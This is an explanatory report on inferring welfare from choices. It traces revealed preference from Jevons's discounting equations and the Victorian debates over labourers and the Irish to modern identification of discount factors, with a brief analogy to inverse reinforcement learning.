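# Human choices as evidence of welfare when some groups are judged mistaken: revealed preference and value learning

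## From a choice to a claim about welfare

Economists often judge what is good for people by looking at what they choose. If a household buys one thing when it could have bought another, economists take the purchase as evidence that the first serves the household better. Some designers of AI systems use a similar method, having a system infer what people want from what they do. The method is less reliable when people make systematic mistakes, and it becomes contentious when an observer decides that one group makes more mistakes than others. In this report, welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person, and a preference is a person's ranking of options, which may not match what the person chooses.

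A labourer whose wages rise by three shillings a week spends the extra money on better food and an occasional evening out, and after a year he has saved nothing. An observer might conclude that spending was best for him, since he knows his own life and could have saved the money. She could equally conclude that spending was a mistake, because he will suffer in the first winter without work. Both conclusions are based on the same behaviour, but they depend on different assumptions about him.

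### The four steps

To get from "he spent it" to "spending it was good for him", the observer has to hold that:

1. He could have saved, and he knew that he could.
2. His beliefs about what saving and spending would bring him were true.
3. His choice followed his preferences.
4. Satisfying those preferences makes his life go better.

She sees none of this directly, and each step can break.

Suppose that no savings bank near him takes deposits as small as three shillings, or that one does but he doesn't know about it. Then his lack of savings isn't evidence that he prefers spending to saving, because saving was not one of the options he was choosing from. Debt can have the same effect if he already owes the rise to a shopkeeper who will not wait for payment.

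He may also be wrong about the facts. Perhaps he thinks the higher wage is permanent when his employer plans to cut it in the spring. His choice is sensible given what he believes, but he ends up worse off than he would have with better information. The philosopher Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, gives a more extreme case in which someone drinks a beverage laced with arsenic because she does not know what arsenic is, and nobody would infer from this that she prefers to die.

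Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, make room for such cases by asking three things about each property of an option: whether the person knows of it, whether it moves him to choose, and whether it bears on how good the option is for him. Their example is a voter considering a candidate named Smith. The voter knows Smith's centrist programme, cares about it and votes partly on it. He is also swayed, without noticing, by Smith's visibility on social media, which a team of supporters has inflated. He does not know that Smith is a manipulator, though this ought to matter to him. The same questions apply to the labourer. The chance of losing his job next winter bears on his welfare whether or not he knows of it, while the smell from a cookshop on payday can move him to choose but hardly bears on his welfare. However, the economist decides what bears on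 a person's welfare, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev admit that nothing guarantees the person would agree.

He may also act against his own preferences. He may resolve every Monday to save some money and have nothing left by Saturday night. Hersch describes a smoker who knows that she could quit, judges correctly that smoking is bad for her, and keeps smoking out of weakness of will. An observer who infers her preferences from her behavior may conclude that she prefers smoking to quitting, when she would say the opposite if asked.

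He may also do exactly what he prefers, with full knowledge, and be no better off, because his preference was not about his own good. He might be sending the three shillings to a sister with a sick child. In Hersch's version, a mildly hungry person gives her sandwich to a famished stranger, knowing that she will stay hungry. She has made no mistake, but her choice is poor evidence of what is good for her.

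The inference from the labourer's choice to his welfare can therefore fail without any error on his part. The lack of a bank is a circumstance, the money for his sister reflects generosity, and even a false belief may have been reasonable given his evidence. An observer who concludes that he chose badly just because his choice does not show what is good for him overlooks most of the possible explanations.

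### Samuelson's revealed preference

Hands's *The Road to Rationalization* traces the economic theory of choice back to the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger built it on utility, by which they meant felt pleasure and pain. This linked choice to welfare, at least for anyone who thought that pleasure is what makes a life go well. In the 1930s and 1940s, economists replaced measured pleasure with bare rankings of better and worse.

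In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson argued that nobody claims to know by introspection how utility behaves, and that the rankings that had replaced it were open to the same doubt. He proposed to build the theory on purchases instead. Ten years later, he wrote that by comparing what different baskets of goods cost at different prices, an economist can infer which basket a buyer prefers, "if there is such a consistent pattern". The inference that a person prefers what he chose to what he could have chosen instead is called revealed preference.

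The pattern is consistent if it satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if a person buys basket A when he could have afforded a different basket B, he never buys B when he could afford A. Suppose he buys A at prices p and B at prices q, and let p·A be the cost of A at prices p. If p·B ≤ p·A, the axiom requires that q·A > q·B.

Suppose the labourer buys only bread and milk. Basket A is 10 loaves and 4 pints, and basket B is 4 loaves and 8 pints.

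| | Loaf | Pint | Cost of A | Cost of B | He buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2d | 2d | 28d | 24d | A |
| June, if bread doubles in price | 4d | 2d | 48d | 32d | B |
| June, if milk doubles in price | 2d | 4d | 36d | 40d | B |

In March he buys A for 28 pence when he could have bought B for 24, so he reveals a preference for A over B. If bread then doubles in price and he switches to B, he is still consistent, because he spends 32 pence and A now costs 48. If milk doubles in price instead and he switches to B, he breaks the axiom, because he pays 40 pence for B when he could have bought A for 36.

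A breach shows an economist only that the two purchases do not fit a single unchanging ranking. In the milk example, a baby born in May would explain it. Consistent choices are just as uninformative about welfare. A labourer can pass the test if he spends every pay rise or misjudges his prospects in the same way each week, and so could a person who reliably picked whatever was worst for him. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* traces this to the order of the concepts. In the older theory, economists started from a preference with some content, such as a preference for pleasure, and judged choices against it. In revealed preference theory, they start from choice, and consistency is a relation between choices that makes no reference to motive.

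The method is even harder to apply to saving. Hands treats choices over time and choices under risk as adaptations that add complexity to the core theory, and the labourer's decision to save involves both. He saves a shilling to buy some future basket of goods at prices nobody yet knows, and he may not live to buy it.

But according to Econlib, Samuelson already wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. Suppose prices change and the labourer buys a different basket, although he can still afford his old one. By the logic of the axiom, he prefers the new basket. To conclude that he is *better off* with it, an economist must also assume that satisfying his preferences improves his life. That assumption is the last of the four steps and is not part of the axiom.

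### From preference to welfare

There are two different grounds for adding the last step. Some philosophers hold that welfare consists in having one's preferences satisfied, which makes that step true by definition. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* takes a version of this view in which the preferences must be informed. The earlier steps still need support, because a preference based on false beliefs does not qualify.

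Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the definition of welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, because people want things for the sake of others and false beliefs lead them to want what is worse for them. They argue instead that preferences are reliable *evidence* of what is good for people when those people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what serves them. Using preferences as evidence in this way does not require a theory of what welfare ultimately is.

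She does need a way to tell when those conditions hold. Hersch reports that Hausman relies on platitudes, claims so widely accepted that they need no theory to back them, such as that enjoyment adds to welfare and illness reduces it. On Hersch's charitable reading, the platitudes show in what sorts of situation people judge their own interests well, and economists may then trust choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. This helps little with the labourer. The platitudes support both uses of the three shillings, since a better dinner brings enjoyment and savings can pay for a doctor, but they don't settle how much weight each should get.

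Hersch further objects that the reasoning that lets economists treat choices as evidence applies equally to life-satisfaction surveys, life expectancy or calorie intake, and that Hausman has given no reason to favor choices when these measures disagree with them. That seems right, though it still leaves choices as one kind of evidence among several. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare (2015)* similarly objects that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available.

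Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, goes much further and argues that nobody can infer welfare from behaviour without assuming something about what people ought to value. Behaviour does not settle, among other things, how to divide up the options or how the satisfaction of a preference translates into experience. People are also unacquainted with options that are new to them. The labourer who has never had ten pounds in the bank, for example, has not weighed the ease of mind it brings and turned it down.

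Kolmar concludes from this that economists who use revealed preference to measure welfare are committed, without admitting it, to claims about what is good for people regardless of their own attitudes. Someone who accepts the gap might still doubt this conclusion, because an economist could try to fill it by asking the labourer what he cares about. But trusting his answer over his spending would also require a judgement about what counts, and that judgement could not be based on his spending.

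### Random and systematic error

Some mistakes in people's choices matter little to an observer who averages over many choices. Suppose that two shillings a week is the best amount for the labourer to save. If he saves one shilling in some weeks and three in others, about equally often, his average over a year will be close to two. These errors are random, meaning that they have no consistent direction and average out. Systematic errors go in the same direction each time, so they do not average out. If he saves nothing week after week, his average is nothing, and a longer record only makes the observer more confident of the wrong figure.

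She observes s\* + b + e, where s\* is the best amount, b is the lean and e is the slip in a given week. Averaging over many weeks removes e and leaves s\* + b, so she can't distinguish a man for whom saving two shillings is best but who leans two shillings low from a man for whom saving nothing is best and who has no lean.

There is good evidence that circumstances can push choices in a consistent direction. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among those choosing and $7.12 among those selling. In a field study by Read and van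 Leeuwen, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the hour of delivery, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier.

Neither result shows which choice is mistaken. As Infante and colleagues point out, $7.12 might be too high or $3.12 too low, and facts about hunger don't determine whether an apple is the more rational snack. They contrast this with household energy, where competing suppliers sell an identical product and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It is fairly safe to call that a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price independently of what the customer thinks. There is no similar independent ranking for choices such as whether to spend a shilling on a good dinner or save it.

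An observer who claims that one group makes a systematic error has more to justify than one who claims that everyone does. Jevons, for example, held that labourers, and above all the Irish poor, erred in how they saved, worked and married. The mug experiment assigned students to questions at random, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain so large a gap. But people don't become labourers or clerks at random. The two groups differ in pay, in how steady their work is and in what they owe, and any of these could lead labourers to save less without making an error. The observer must also decide whose saving counts as the correct amount, and the most familiar standard is the habits of her own class. If she claims that everyone makes the error, she at least has to suspect her own choices too.

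### The same inference in machine learning

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want or what is good for them, instead of being told it in full. The designer often represents a person's aims by a reward function, which gives numerical scores to states and actions. A policy is a rule for what someone does in each situation. The labourer's policy is to spend whatever comes in, and his reward function would show how much he values a good dinner relative to a pound in the bank. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the attempt to infer the reward function from observed behaviour. This is closely analogous to the economist's problem, because the designer must also assume something about how well behaviour tracks aims before she can get an answer from the data. If she assumes that the labourer acts as well as he can for his own ends, the system will infer that he cares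 little for savings, but if she assumes that he is short-sighted, it may infer from the same behaviour that he cares about them a good deal.

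## Jevons on labourers who save and marry badly, and the case against him

The assumption that labourers are short-sighted is much older than machine learning. In 1871 Jevons put short-sightedness into economic theory as a weakness of every human mind, and he also held that some classes and races were more short-sighted than others. He argued that everyone has this weakness from a premise about what is best for people. He gave much less support for his claim about groups, and the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill had already attacked similar claims.

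### The equations

Jevons, in *The Theory of Political Economy*, considers someone who has a stock of goods and must make it last for a number of days. His method of dividing it relies on the "final degree of utility", which economists now call marginal utility and which he writes as v. It is the benefit of the last small portion consumed. One pound of bread a day keeps a man from starving, a second keeps him in comfort, and a third is nearly superfluous, so v falls as the day's ration grows. If the last slice on Monday brings less benefit than one more slice would bring on Thursday, he gains by keeping it until Thursday, and he goes on gaining in this way until the two are equal. The best division is therefore the one where

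v₁ = v₂ = v₃ = … = vₙ

Food can spoil, however, and some of the days may never matter. Jevons allows for this by multiplying each v by p, the probability that the portion set aside for that day will be of use:

v₁p₁ = v₂p₂ = … = vₙpₙ

He writes that "a being of perfect good sense and foresight" would divide the stock in this way. The shares need not be equal. In his example, a ship is short of food on a voyage that will last between ten and thirty days. The crew do best to eat equal rations for ten days and smaller ones after that, because each further day at sea is less likely than the one before. If they divided the food equally over thirty days, they would go hungry from the start for the sake of days they may never spend at sea, and if they ate it all in ten, they would almost certainly starve afterwards.

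He then adds a factor q to describe how people actually behave. It is the ratio between the force with which a future pleasure moves someone now and the force it will have when it arrives. If q is one half for next month, the prospect of a dinner next month counts for half as much with him as an equal dinner tonight. Economists call this discounting, which means giving a future benefit less weight than an equal present one. People tend to divide their stock so that

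v₁p₁q₁ = v₂p₂q₂ = … = vₙpₙqₙ

Suppose a labourer has 21 shillings to last three weeks and is certain to need money in each of them, so every p is one. Suppose also that the benefit of the last shilling he spends in a week is inversely proportional to his total spending that week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending with perfect foresight (q = 1 throughout) | 7s | 7s | 7s |
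| His actual q | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Spending with those values of q | 12s | 6s | 3s |

In the last row, the final shilling of the third week does him four times as much good as the final shilling of the first, so he would have been better off moving some money from the first week to the third. But a man with perfect foresight would spend the same sums if his chance of needing the money fell to a half in the second week and a quarter in the third.

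Jevons treats any q below one as a departure from the greatest benefit because he defines that benefit as the largest possible sum of pleasures minus pains, where the quantity of each feeling is its intensity multiplied by its duration. A dinner next month adds as much to that sum as the same dinner tonight. The date affects only how strongly someone feels the prospect of the dinner, so once he has allowed for uncertainty, the date should not affect his choice. This argument assumes that the best life for a person is the one with the greatest total, whenever the pleasures come, and Jevons did not derive that assumption from observing how people spend money. The historian of economics Peart (2021) points out in *On Making and Remaking Ourselves and Others* that Jevons was stricter here than today's behavioural paternalists, who want policy to correct people's biases but do not regard all discounting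 as irrational.

Nothing in Jevons's equations is specific to labourers. He writes that "no human mind is constituted in this perfect way", and he calls discounting "our tendency", so he includes himself. He calls the q's "undetermined fractions" and does not measure them for anybody.

### Where class and race come in

Jevons ranks groups in an earlier chapter, where he discusses the anticipation of future feelings. He says that its strength varies with circumstances, individual character and "the intellectual standing of the race". He writes that the class or race with the most foresight will work most for the future, while the "untutored savage", like a child, sees only a few days ahead. In terms of the later equations, he is claiming that q falls faster in some groups than in others. However, he names no class and gives no figures, and by his own account he hardly uses statistics in the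 book.

When Jevons turns from saving to work, he instead explains differences between people by their tastes. In his theory, a man works until the pain of a little more labour equals the benefit of what he would earn by it. Artisans and mill-hands had been taking shorter hours as their real wages rose, and Jevons infers that they prefer ease to further wealth. He does not call this a mistake. He also claims that "a man of lower race", for which his example is a black man, enjoys possessions less and dislikes labour more, and so stops working sooner. He has no evidence for this either, but it is a claim about tastes, and by his own theory someone who really had those tastes would be right to work less.

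Jevons therefore interprets low saving as a failure to pursue one's own good, and stopping work early as success in pursuing a different one. He offers no test for which interpretation fits a given group. He also quotes with approval Bishop Berkeley's question whether Irish peasants would work harder if they were used to eating beef and wearing shoes, which suggests that people's wants depend partly on what they have had the chance to get used to.

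### What labourers did wrong, and what he proposed

Jevons made his more specific accusations in lectures and articles on social policy. Peart quotes at length from his 1869 address as president of the Manchester Statistical Society. In it he said that pauperism came from everything wrong in "our social arrangements", but he expected little from higher wages. He thought an artisan might spend intemperately however much he earned, and the slightest misfortune could then put him or his family in the workhouse. Jevons thought general education came closest to a cure, and he supported making it compulsory.

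"Amusements of the People" (1878) is about how workers spend their money and free time. Jevons writes that "they earn well, but they spend badly" (*Methods of Social Reform and Other Papers*, 1883). Part of his evidence comes from the train from Hull to Manchester, which he had taken on several Monday evenings on his way home from Norway or Sweden. He contrasts the "rich, rowdy, drunken artisans" of England with the poor but well-mannered peasants he had just left. He admits that Monday evening may have been an unusually bad time and that only a small percentage of artisans were really rowdy and drunken, which makes these journeys weak evidence about how a whole class spends its wages.

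Jevons also puts much of the blame for bad habits on centuries of ignorance and mistaken legislation, and on a "dominant aristocracy" that had frowned on popular amusements and finally suppressed them. Landowners kept people off their estates, magistrates had closed the fairs, and a working man in a grimy street had few places to go except the public house. If that is right, his drinking is poor evidence that he prefers drink to a concert or a walk. Jevons's main proposals fit this diagnosis. He wanted every town to have a public park with a winter garden, a music pavilion and regular music. He even defends the factory girl whom moralists scold for wearing a smart bonnet, and asks how she could spend good earnings better than in "aping" her betters.

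However, he wanted to change people's tastes as well as add to their options. He thought that music-hall songs were inane and that audiences needed to acquire better taste. Peart reports that he elsewhere recommended free libraries to counteract the "penny dreadfuls" that poor people read. Someone who chooses a penny dreadful may be right about how much he will enjoy it. Jevons is judging what people ought to enjoy, and his equations provide no basis for that judgement.

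Peart also lists overwork among the systematic mistakes that Jevons attributed to the poor. This is hard to reconcile with his theory of labour, in which he says it would be inconsistent with human nature to keep working once the pain outweighs the desire for what the work brings. He could still call a labourer overworked if the man ignored the exhaustion he would feel later, again a matter of q.

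The charge about marriage comes from Jevons's 1882 essay "Married Women in Factories". According to Peart, Jevons held that women who worked in factories tended to marry the wrong sort of man and had too many children while they were working. She cites the whole essay for the claim about husbands and does not quote a sentence in which he makes it, so this is the least well-supported claim on her list. His remedy was to bar married women from factories while they had children under three. The age limit suggests that the rule was meant at least partly to protect infants. Someone could support the ban without thinking that a mother was mistaken about her own good, because she might judge her own interests well and still leave her baby worse off by going to the mill.

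### The will as sole criterion

These judgements are in tension with other parts of the *Theory*. Jevons says that anything a person desires and works for "must be assumed to possess for him utility", and that economists treat people as they are, not as they ought to be. He calls a person's own inclination "the sole criterion, for the time" of what is useful to that person, and says that every mind is "inscrutable to every other mind". In the chapter on exchange, he argues that nobody buys a thing unless he expects to gain from it, and that perfect freedom of exchange "must be to the advantage of all".

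Peart suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. On her reading, Jevons thought that people generally choose well in decisions made at a single moment, such as how much sugar to buy, but go wrong in decisions about how to spread things over time, such as when to marry and how much to save. The words "for the time" support her. But a labourer's purchase can be both kinds of decision, because the shilling he spends on beer on Saturday night is also a shilling he does not save. The purchase is to his advantage according to the chapter on exchange, but it may be a mistake according to the equations with q in them.

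Jevons separates economics from morals when he discusses gambling, but not when he discusses saving. If a gambler can find no better use for his money than the gaming table, Jevons says, there is nothing more to say "economically speaking", and the question becomes "a moral, legislative, or political one". For saving, he says that economics itself must "point out the mode of consuming" a stock to the greatest advantage, and he works out the answer in equations. So the book contains two standards of welfare, what a person wants now and the undiscounted total over his life. They are guaranteed to agree only when q is one, and Jevons says that it never is.

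The second standard is hard to apply because other minds are inscrutable. To say that a labourer discounts, an observer has to know how much pleasure he will get from his money in twenty years, and know it better than he does. She does not have to compare his feelings with her own, because q relates two feelings within one mind.

### Averages, and the Irish

Jevons knew that individual behaviour is erratic. When the price of sugar rises, some households give it up and many change nothing, but he expected average consumption in a large population to fall smoothly because accidental causes cancel out. Peart reads him as dividing consumers' mistakes in a similar way, with random errors cancelling out in the average and policy correcting systematic ones, above all discounting. This division is partly Peart's own, since Jevons's remarks about sugar concern accidental causes in general and not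 mistakes in particular. But it does follow from his equations, because the average of many discount factors (q) below one is also below one. The effects of low wages and irregular work would also survive averaging.

Peart and Levy (2020) go further, writing that in Jevons's account poor people, and "especially poor Irish people", were naturally prone to these mistakes. As evidence, they cite an 1870 text by Jevons, which they say shows that class stood for race when the Irish were involved. They openly describe their history, *Economists, Race, and Racism*, as not neutral. Peart's article of the following year has nearly the same sentence about the poor, without the reference to the Irish.

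The evidence that Jevons blamed the Irish in particular, however, is weaker than the evidence that he blamed labourers in general. Peart (2001), in *Theory, Application and the Canon*, says that Jevons wrote little directly about Ireland. He objected to Mill's plan for Irish land reform because it was too sweeping, but he favoured peasant ownership on a smaller scale, which would be surprising if he thought better institutions could not help the Irish. Two other historians of economics, Michael White and Terence Hutchison, debated the matter in a journal in 1993 and 1994. White published a note on "the Irish factor" in Jevons's statistics, Hutchison rebutted it, and each then replied once more, White under the title "A Five Per Cent Racist?"

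### Mill against Carlyle and Greg

By the time the *Theory* appeared, British writers had been arguing for more than twenty years about whether the choices of poor people revealed a defect in them. Peart and Levy start with Jamaica, where unemployment rose after Britain abolished its tariff on sugar. In 1849 the essayist Thomas Carlyle claimed that the former slaves' refusal to work proved them naturally inferior and justified enslaving them again. Mill replied the next year that they were not working because wages were too low. He added that Carlyle had not called for enslaving white workers in Britain when they went on strike for higher wages. Both groups had refused work at the wage offered, but Carlyle took this as evidence of a defect only in the former slaves.

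Mill made a similar argument about Ireland in his *Principles of Political Economy* of 1848. He said Irish tenants had little reason to work hard or invest because the landownership system denied them the fruits of their labour. He also blamed a religion that discouraged every form of population control, including late marriage. He called attributing differences in conduct to "inherent natural differences" the most "vulgar" way to avoid thinking about social influences. He proposed to make the tenants owners and compensate the landlords.

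The political economist W. R. Greg answered Mill in 1869. Greg predicted that the new owner would fall behind on his payments, neglect the farm, drink, run into debt and sell to the nearest great landlord. He wrote that Mill had forgotten that "an Irishman is an Irishman, and not an average human being". Events could help to settle this disagreement, unlike much of the debate. If the same people save and improve their land once they own it, the old system of tenure was probably the problem. If they do not, Greg's view becomes more plausible, although a new owner might also fail because his plot is too small or his debts are too large.

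Greg also made the charge about marriage, much more explicitly than Jevons does in anything Peart and Levy quote. In an 1868 essay, he wrote that the careless Irishman "multiplies like rabbits" while the prudent Scot marries late and leaves few children, so that over time the worse race would crowd out the better. Charles Darwin quoted the comparison in *The Descent of Man*. Mill thought people would restrain themselves if they had reason to, and he expected the Irish to make more prudent choices under better institutions. Greg thought the Irish would change only if others directed them.

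On Jamaica, Greg considered the objection that a free man who prefers leisure to goods may be entitled to it, and may even be wiser than his critics. He rejected this in 1866 on the ground that God had made all men to advance. He held that the former slave "must improve, or die out", and that England should compel him to improve if he would not do so by himself. Greg judged Jamaicans' choices here by how much they produced and by what he regarded as civilisation, without claiming that they had misjudged their own welfare.

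Mill did not share that standard. He saw nothing wrong with a society whose output had stopped growing because its people preferred more leisure, and he disliked the idea that struggling to get ahead is the normal state of human beings. He and Greg could have agreed on how much Jamaicans worked and still disagreed about whether it was too little.

### Mill's own exceptions

Mill's trust in people's choices also had limits. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people learn to choose well by choosing, and that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it usually does so "wrongly, and in the wrong place". But in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that a people is ready to govern itself only if it is willing to accept self-government, willing to do what is needed to preserve it, and capable of the self-restraint it demands. He allowed that despotic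 rule might occasionally be best for a people that failed to meet these conditions.

Mill had a personal stake in the question, having worked for the East India Company for most of his adult life. In an 1858 memorandum for the company, he argued that the people of India were showing they were ready for self-government. Peart and Levy quote the political theorist Alan Ryan, who called Mill's position "self-abolishing imperialism", meaning that the purpose of British rule was to make itself unnecessary. They accept that Mill paid too little attention to who would decide when a people was ready and how long that would take.

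These exceptions do not undermine Mill's defence of the Irish tenant, because readiness for self-government is different from how much a man saves. Mill also attributed unreadiness to habits that better government could change, not to race. But his example shows that someone can reject racial explanations and still rank whole peoples by their competence to choose, with the rulers as judges.

### Wicksteed on not saving

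George Stigler described the economist Philip Wicksteed as Jevons's only follower, but Wicksteed took a very different view of saving. Peart reports that in 1910 he wrote that it is not wise to provide for old age without a fair prospect of "making old age tolerable without making youth and maturity intolerable". He noted that even among well-to-do people only a minority think it wise to save up for a house, and that the wisdom of saving has a natural limit for a rich man too.

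Even Jevons's rule does not require everyone to save. With q equal to one, a labourer should set a shilling aside only if it will do him more good later than it does now, and a man who will be as poor next year as he is this year has no reason to save it. Old age is a harder case, because his wages will stop and a shilling may then be worth a great deal to him.

Wicksteed's argument is strongest when small sums make no real difference. Suppose the labourer can save sixpence a week only by going without coal, and after thirty years he would still end up in the workhouse. Saving would make his working life worse and gain him almost nothing. Jevons's equations assume that each extra portion brings a little less benefit than the one before. If most of the benefit comes only once savings reach a large amount, following the equations can lead the labourer to save when he would be better off spending.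 This does not show that most labourers were in that position, but for those who were, having no savings could be the result of good foresight.

Wicksteed also tolerated inconsistency, and thought that nobody's preferences are completely consistent. A man might buy a knife for a shilling because it seems cheap and refuse to pay a shilling for a pamphlet because it seems dear, yet choose the pamphlet if offered either as a present. Peart connects this with Wicksteed's view that thinking takes effort. If so, a sensible person will not compare every option with every other, and his choices will sometimes conflict.

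### The return to presumed competence

For several decades, leading economists were closer to Jevons than to Wicksteed. Peart finds that Alfred Marshall, A. C. Pigou and Irving Fisher all thought people were too impatient and lacked willpower. Peart and Levy describe how Pigou, Fisher and the American economist John Commons worried about improvidence, drink and lack of sexual restraint among the lower classes, often without making clear whether they meant a class or a race. Some economists went on to support eugenics, including forced sterilisation.

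The presumption that people are about equally competent returned towards the middle of the twentieth century, in London, among the Austrian economists and above all in Chicago. Discounting was central to the change because so many of the racial claims had been about foresight. Frank Knight, reviewing Fisher's *Theory of Interest* in 1931, doubted the connection economists commonly drew between race and discounting. Stigler, Knight's student, argued in his dissertation that discounting had no place in the theory of an abstract economic person, and he and Gary Becker used the argument again in 1977. Milton Friedman's 1957 theory of consumption also assumed that people do not discount the future.

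According to Peart and Levy, these economists assumed equal competence rather than inferring it from measurements of how much different groups discount the future. The assumption has an advantage, because an economist who finds that labourers save little must consider their wages, debts or risks before she can blame their character. The disadvantage is that she can no longer say that anyone, including herself, saves too little because the future feels too far away.

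However, one can treat groups as equally competent without assuming that nobody discounts the future. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, like Jevons, held that everyone does, but he regarded discounting as a feature of all human action and argued that Asians and Africans act from the same motives as Europeans.

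## Mistake, taste or circumstance: what spending can and cannot show

Even if everyone discounts the future, as Jevons and Mises both believed, an observer still has to find out how much a particular person discounts it. She can see how he spreads his spending over time, but Jevons's equations relate this to discounting multiplied by risk. She therefore can't tell from his spending alone how much is due to discounting, the only one of the two that could be an error.

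### Only the product shows

Jevons held that people tend to divide a stock so that v × p × q (marginal benefit, probability of use and the weight they give to a later period) is the same in every period. If k is the common value, then in each period

pq = k / v

An observer who sees what someone spends, and knows how v falls as spending rises, can calculate pq for each period relative to the first. She can't separate p from q, because the person's spending stays the same when a change in one offsets a change in the other.

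Suppose a man has 70 units of money to last three periods. The benefit of spending c units in a period is ln c, the natural logarithm of c, so v = 1/c and pq is proportional to spending. He spends 40, then 20, then 10, so the values of pq are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. At least three explanations fit these values.

He may be short-sighted, in which case all three periods are certain to matter, so p is always 1, and q is 1, 1/2 and 1/4.

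He may face a risk. Perhaps he has a one-in-two chance of living to use money in the second period and a one-in-four chance in the third, or perhaps the club that holds his savings is likely to fail. Then p is 1, 1/2 and 1/4 in the three periods, while q is 1 in every period.

Or his needs may change. If his children leave home, so that he feeds four people in the first period, two in the second and only himself in the third, he spends ten units a head throughout. A change in taste would have the same effect, for example if he enjoys a night out twice as much at twenty as he will at forty.

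Now suppose that a well-meaning law makes him spend the same amount in each period, which is 23⅓ units. Whether this helps him depends on which story is true:

| Why he spends 40, 20, 10 | Weights on the three periods in his welfare | Total as he spends | Total with equal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | 1, 1, 1 | 8.99 | 9.45 |
| Risk | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 5.76 | 5.51 |
| Changing needs or tastes | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 5.76 | 5.51 |
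| Some risk and some short-sightedness | 1, 3/4, 1/2 | 7.09 | 7.09 |

The totals can be compared only within a row. If he is short-sighted, the law helps him as much as having a sixth more to spend in every period. If he faces a risk, the law hurts him as much as losing about 13 percent of his money.

In the last row, p is 1, 3/4 and 1/2 and q is 1, 2/3 and 1/2, which again gives products of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Here he really is short-sighted, and the best division would be about 31, 23 and 16. But the law overcorrects and leaves him almost exactly as well off as before. An observer can therefore correctly identify a mistake and still fail to help, because she misjudges its size.

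Even the product depends on an assumption about v. If the benefit of extra money falls faster, so that v = 1/c², the same spending implies products of 1, 1/4 and 1/16. Someone for whom the benefit falls this fast must discount the future more heavily than other people to spend so unevenly.

The p in the equation is also the man's own estimate of the probability. He may wrongly believe that the savings club is about to fail, which is an error about the club and not about the value of his future. Showing him the club's accounts could correct it, and he would then save more without any law.

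The observer can look for evidence outside the spending record. Mortality tables and the history of failed savings clubs can help her estimate p, and she can count the children. She could then divide the product by her estimate of p, adjust for needs, and call what remains q. But the remainder would also include the effect of any risk or need she had overlooked, which would look like short-sightedness.

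This is particularly serious when she compares groups. Suppose a clerk and a labourer discount the future equally, with q at 1, 0.8 and 0.6 over three periods. The clerk's savings are safe, so he spends about 29, 23 and 18 of his 70 units in those periods. The labourer has only a 62 percent chance of benefiting from money he saves for the second period, and a 42 percent chance for the third, so he spends about 40, 20 and 10. If she assumes that both men's savings are safe, she will conclude that the labourer is much more short-sighted, when the two differ only in how dangerous or insecure their lives are.

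### Discount factors in modern economics

Economists face the same difficulty in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who make a decision repeatedly. In each period a person considers her situation and picks one of several options. Her choice gives her some immediate benefit and partly determines her next situation. She picks the option with the highest sum of immediate benefit, expected future benefit multiplied by a discount factor, and a random element that changes each period. The discount factor lies between zero and one and has the same role as Jevons's q.

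A simplified case shows the problem. Let a be the immediate benefit of saving compared with spending, which will usually be negative, let F be how much better the future looks if the person saves, and let d be the discount factor. Under the usual assumption about the random element,

log odds of saving = a + dF

If the labourer saves on one payday in four, his log odds of saving are ln(1/3), or about −1.1. Suppose F is 2. A discount factor of 0.9 fits his behaviour if going without a good dinner now lowers his utility by 2.9, since −2.9 + 1.8 = −1.1. A discount factor of 0.2 fits equally well if going without lowers it by 1.5. He could be patient and find saving very painful, or impatient and find it less painful.

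In the full models, F itself depends on the discount factor and on all the later benefits, but the difficulty remains. Whatever discount factor an economist picks, from zero up to but not including one, she can find a set of benefits that fits the observed choices perfectly. The discount factor is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data do not determine a unique value for it. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace this result to John Rust in 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. According to Abbring and Daljord, economists usually respond by assuming a plausible value, such as 0.95, or a convenient mathematical form for the benefits.

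A better response is to find two situations in which the immediate benefit is the same but the future is different. Economists call the assumption that the immediate benefit is the same an exclusion restriction. Suppose the labourer learns in March that his mill will close next winter. A good dinner is as pleasant in April as it was in February, so a stays the same, but F rises from 2 to 4 because his savings now matter more. If he starts saving on every second payday, his log odds rise from −1.1 to 0. This change of 1.1 equals d × 2, so his discount factor d is 0.55.

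Abbring and Daljord describe a case from Medicare Part D, the American insurance programme for prescription drugs. In the data they discuss, patients paid 25 percent of the cost of their drugs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future buys as usual until she reaches $2,510, while one who looks ahead starts to cut back earlier if she is close to that amount late in the year. The exclusion restriction is that a given drug does a patient as much good when her total is low as when it is nearly $2,510.

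This helps less than many economists had thought. Abbring and Daljord show that one such restriction usually leaves a few possible discount factors instead of one. In one of their numerical examples, the same choices fit both 0.34 and 0.95, so the person could be judged either reckless or prudent. This happens because F also changes with the discount factor, so a small response can come from someone who cares little about a large change in her prospects or from someone who cares a lot about a small one.

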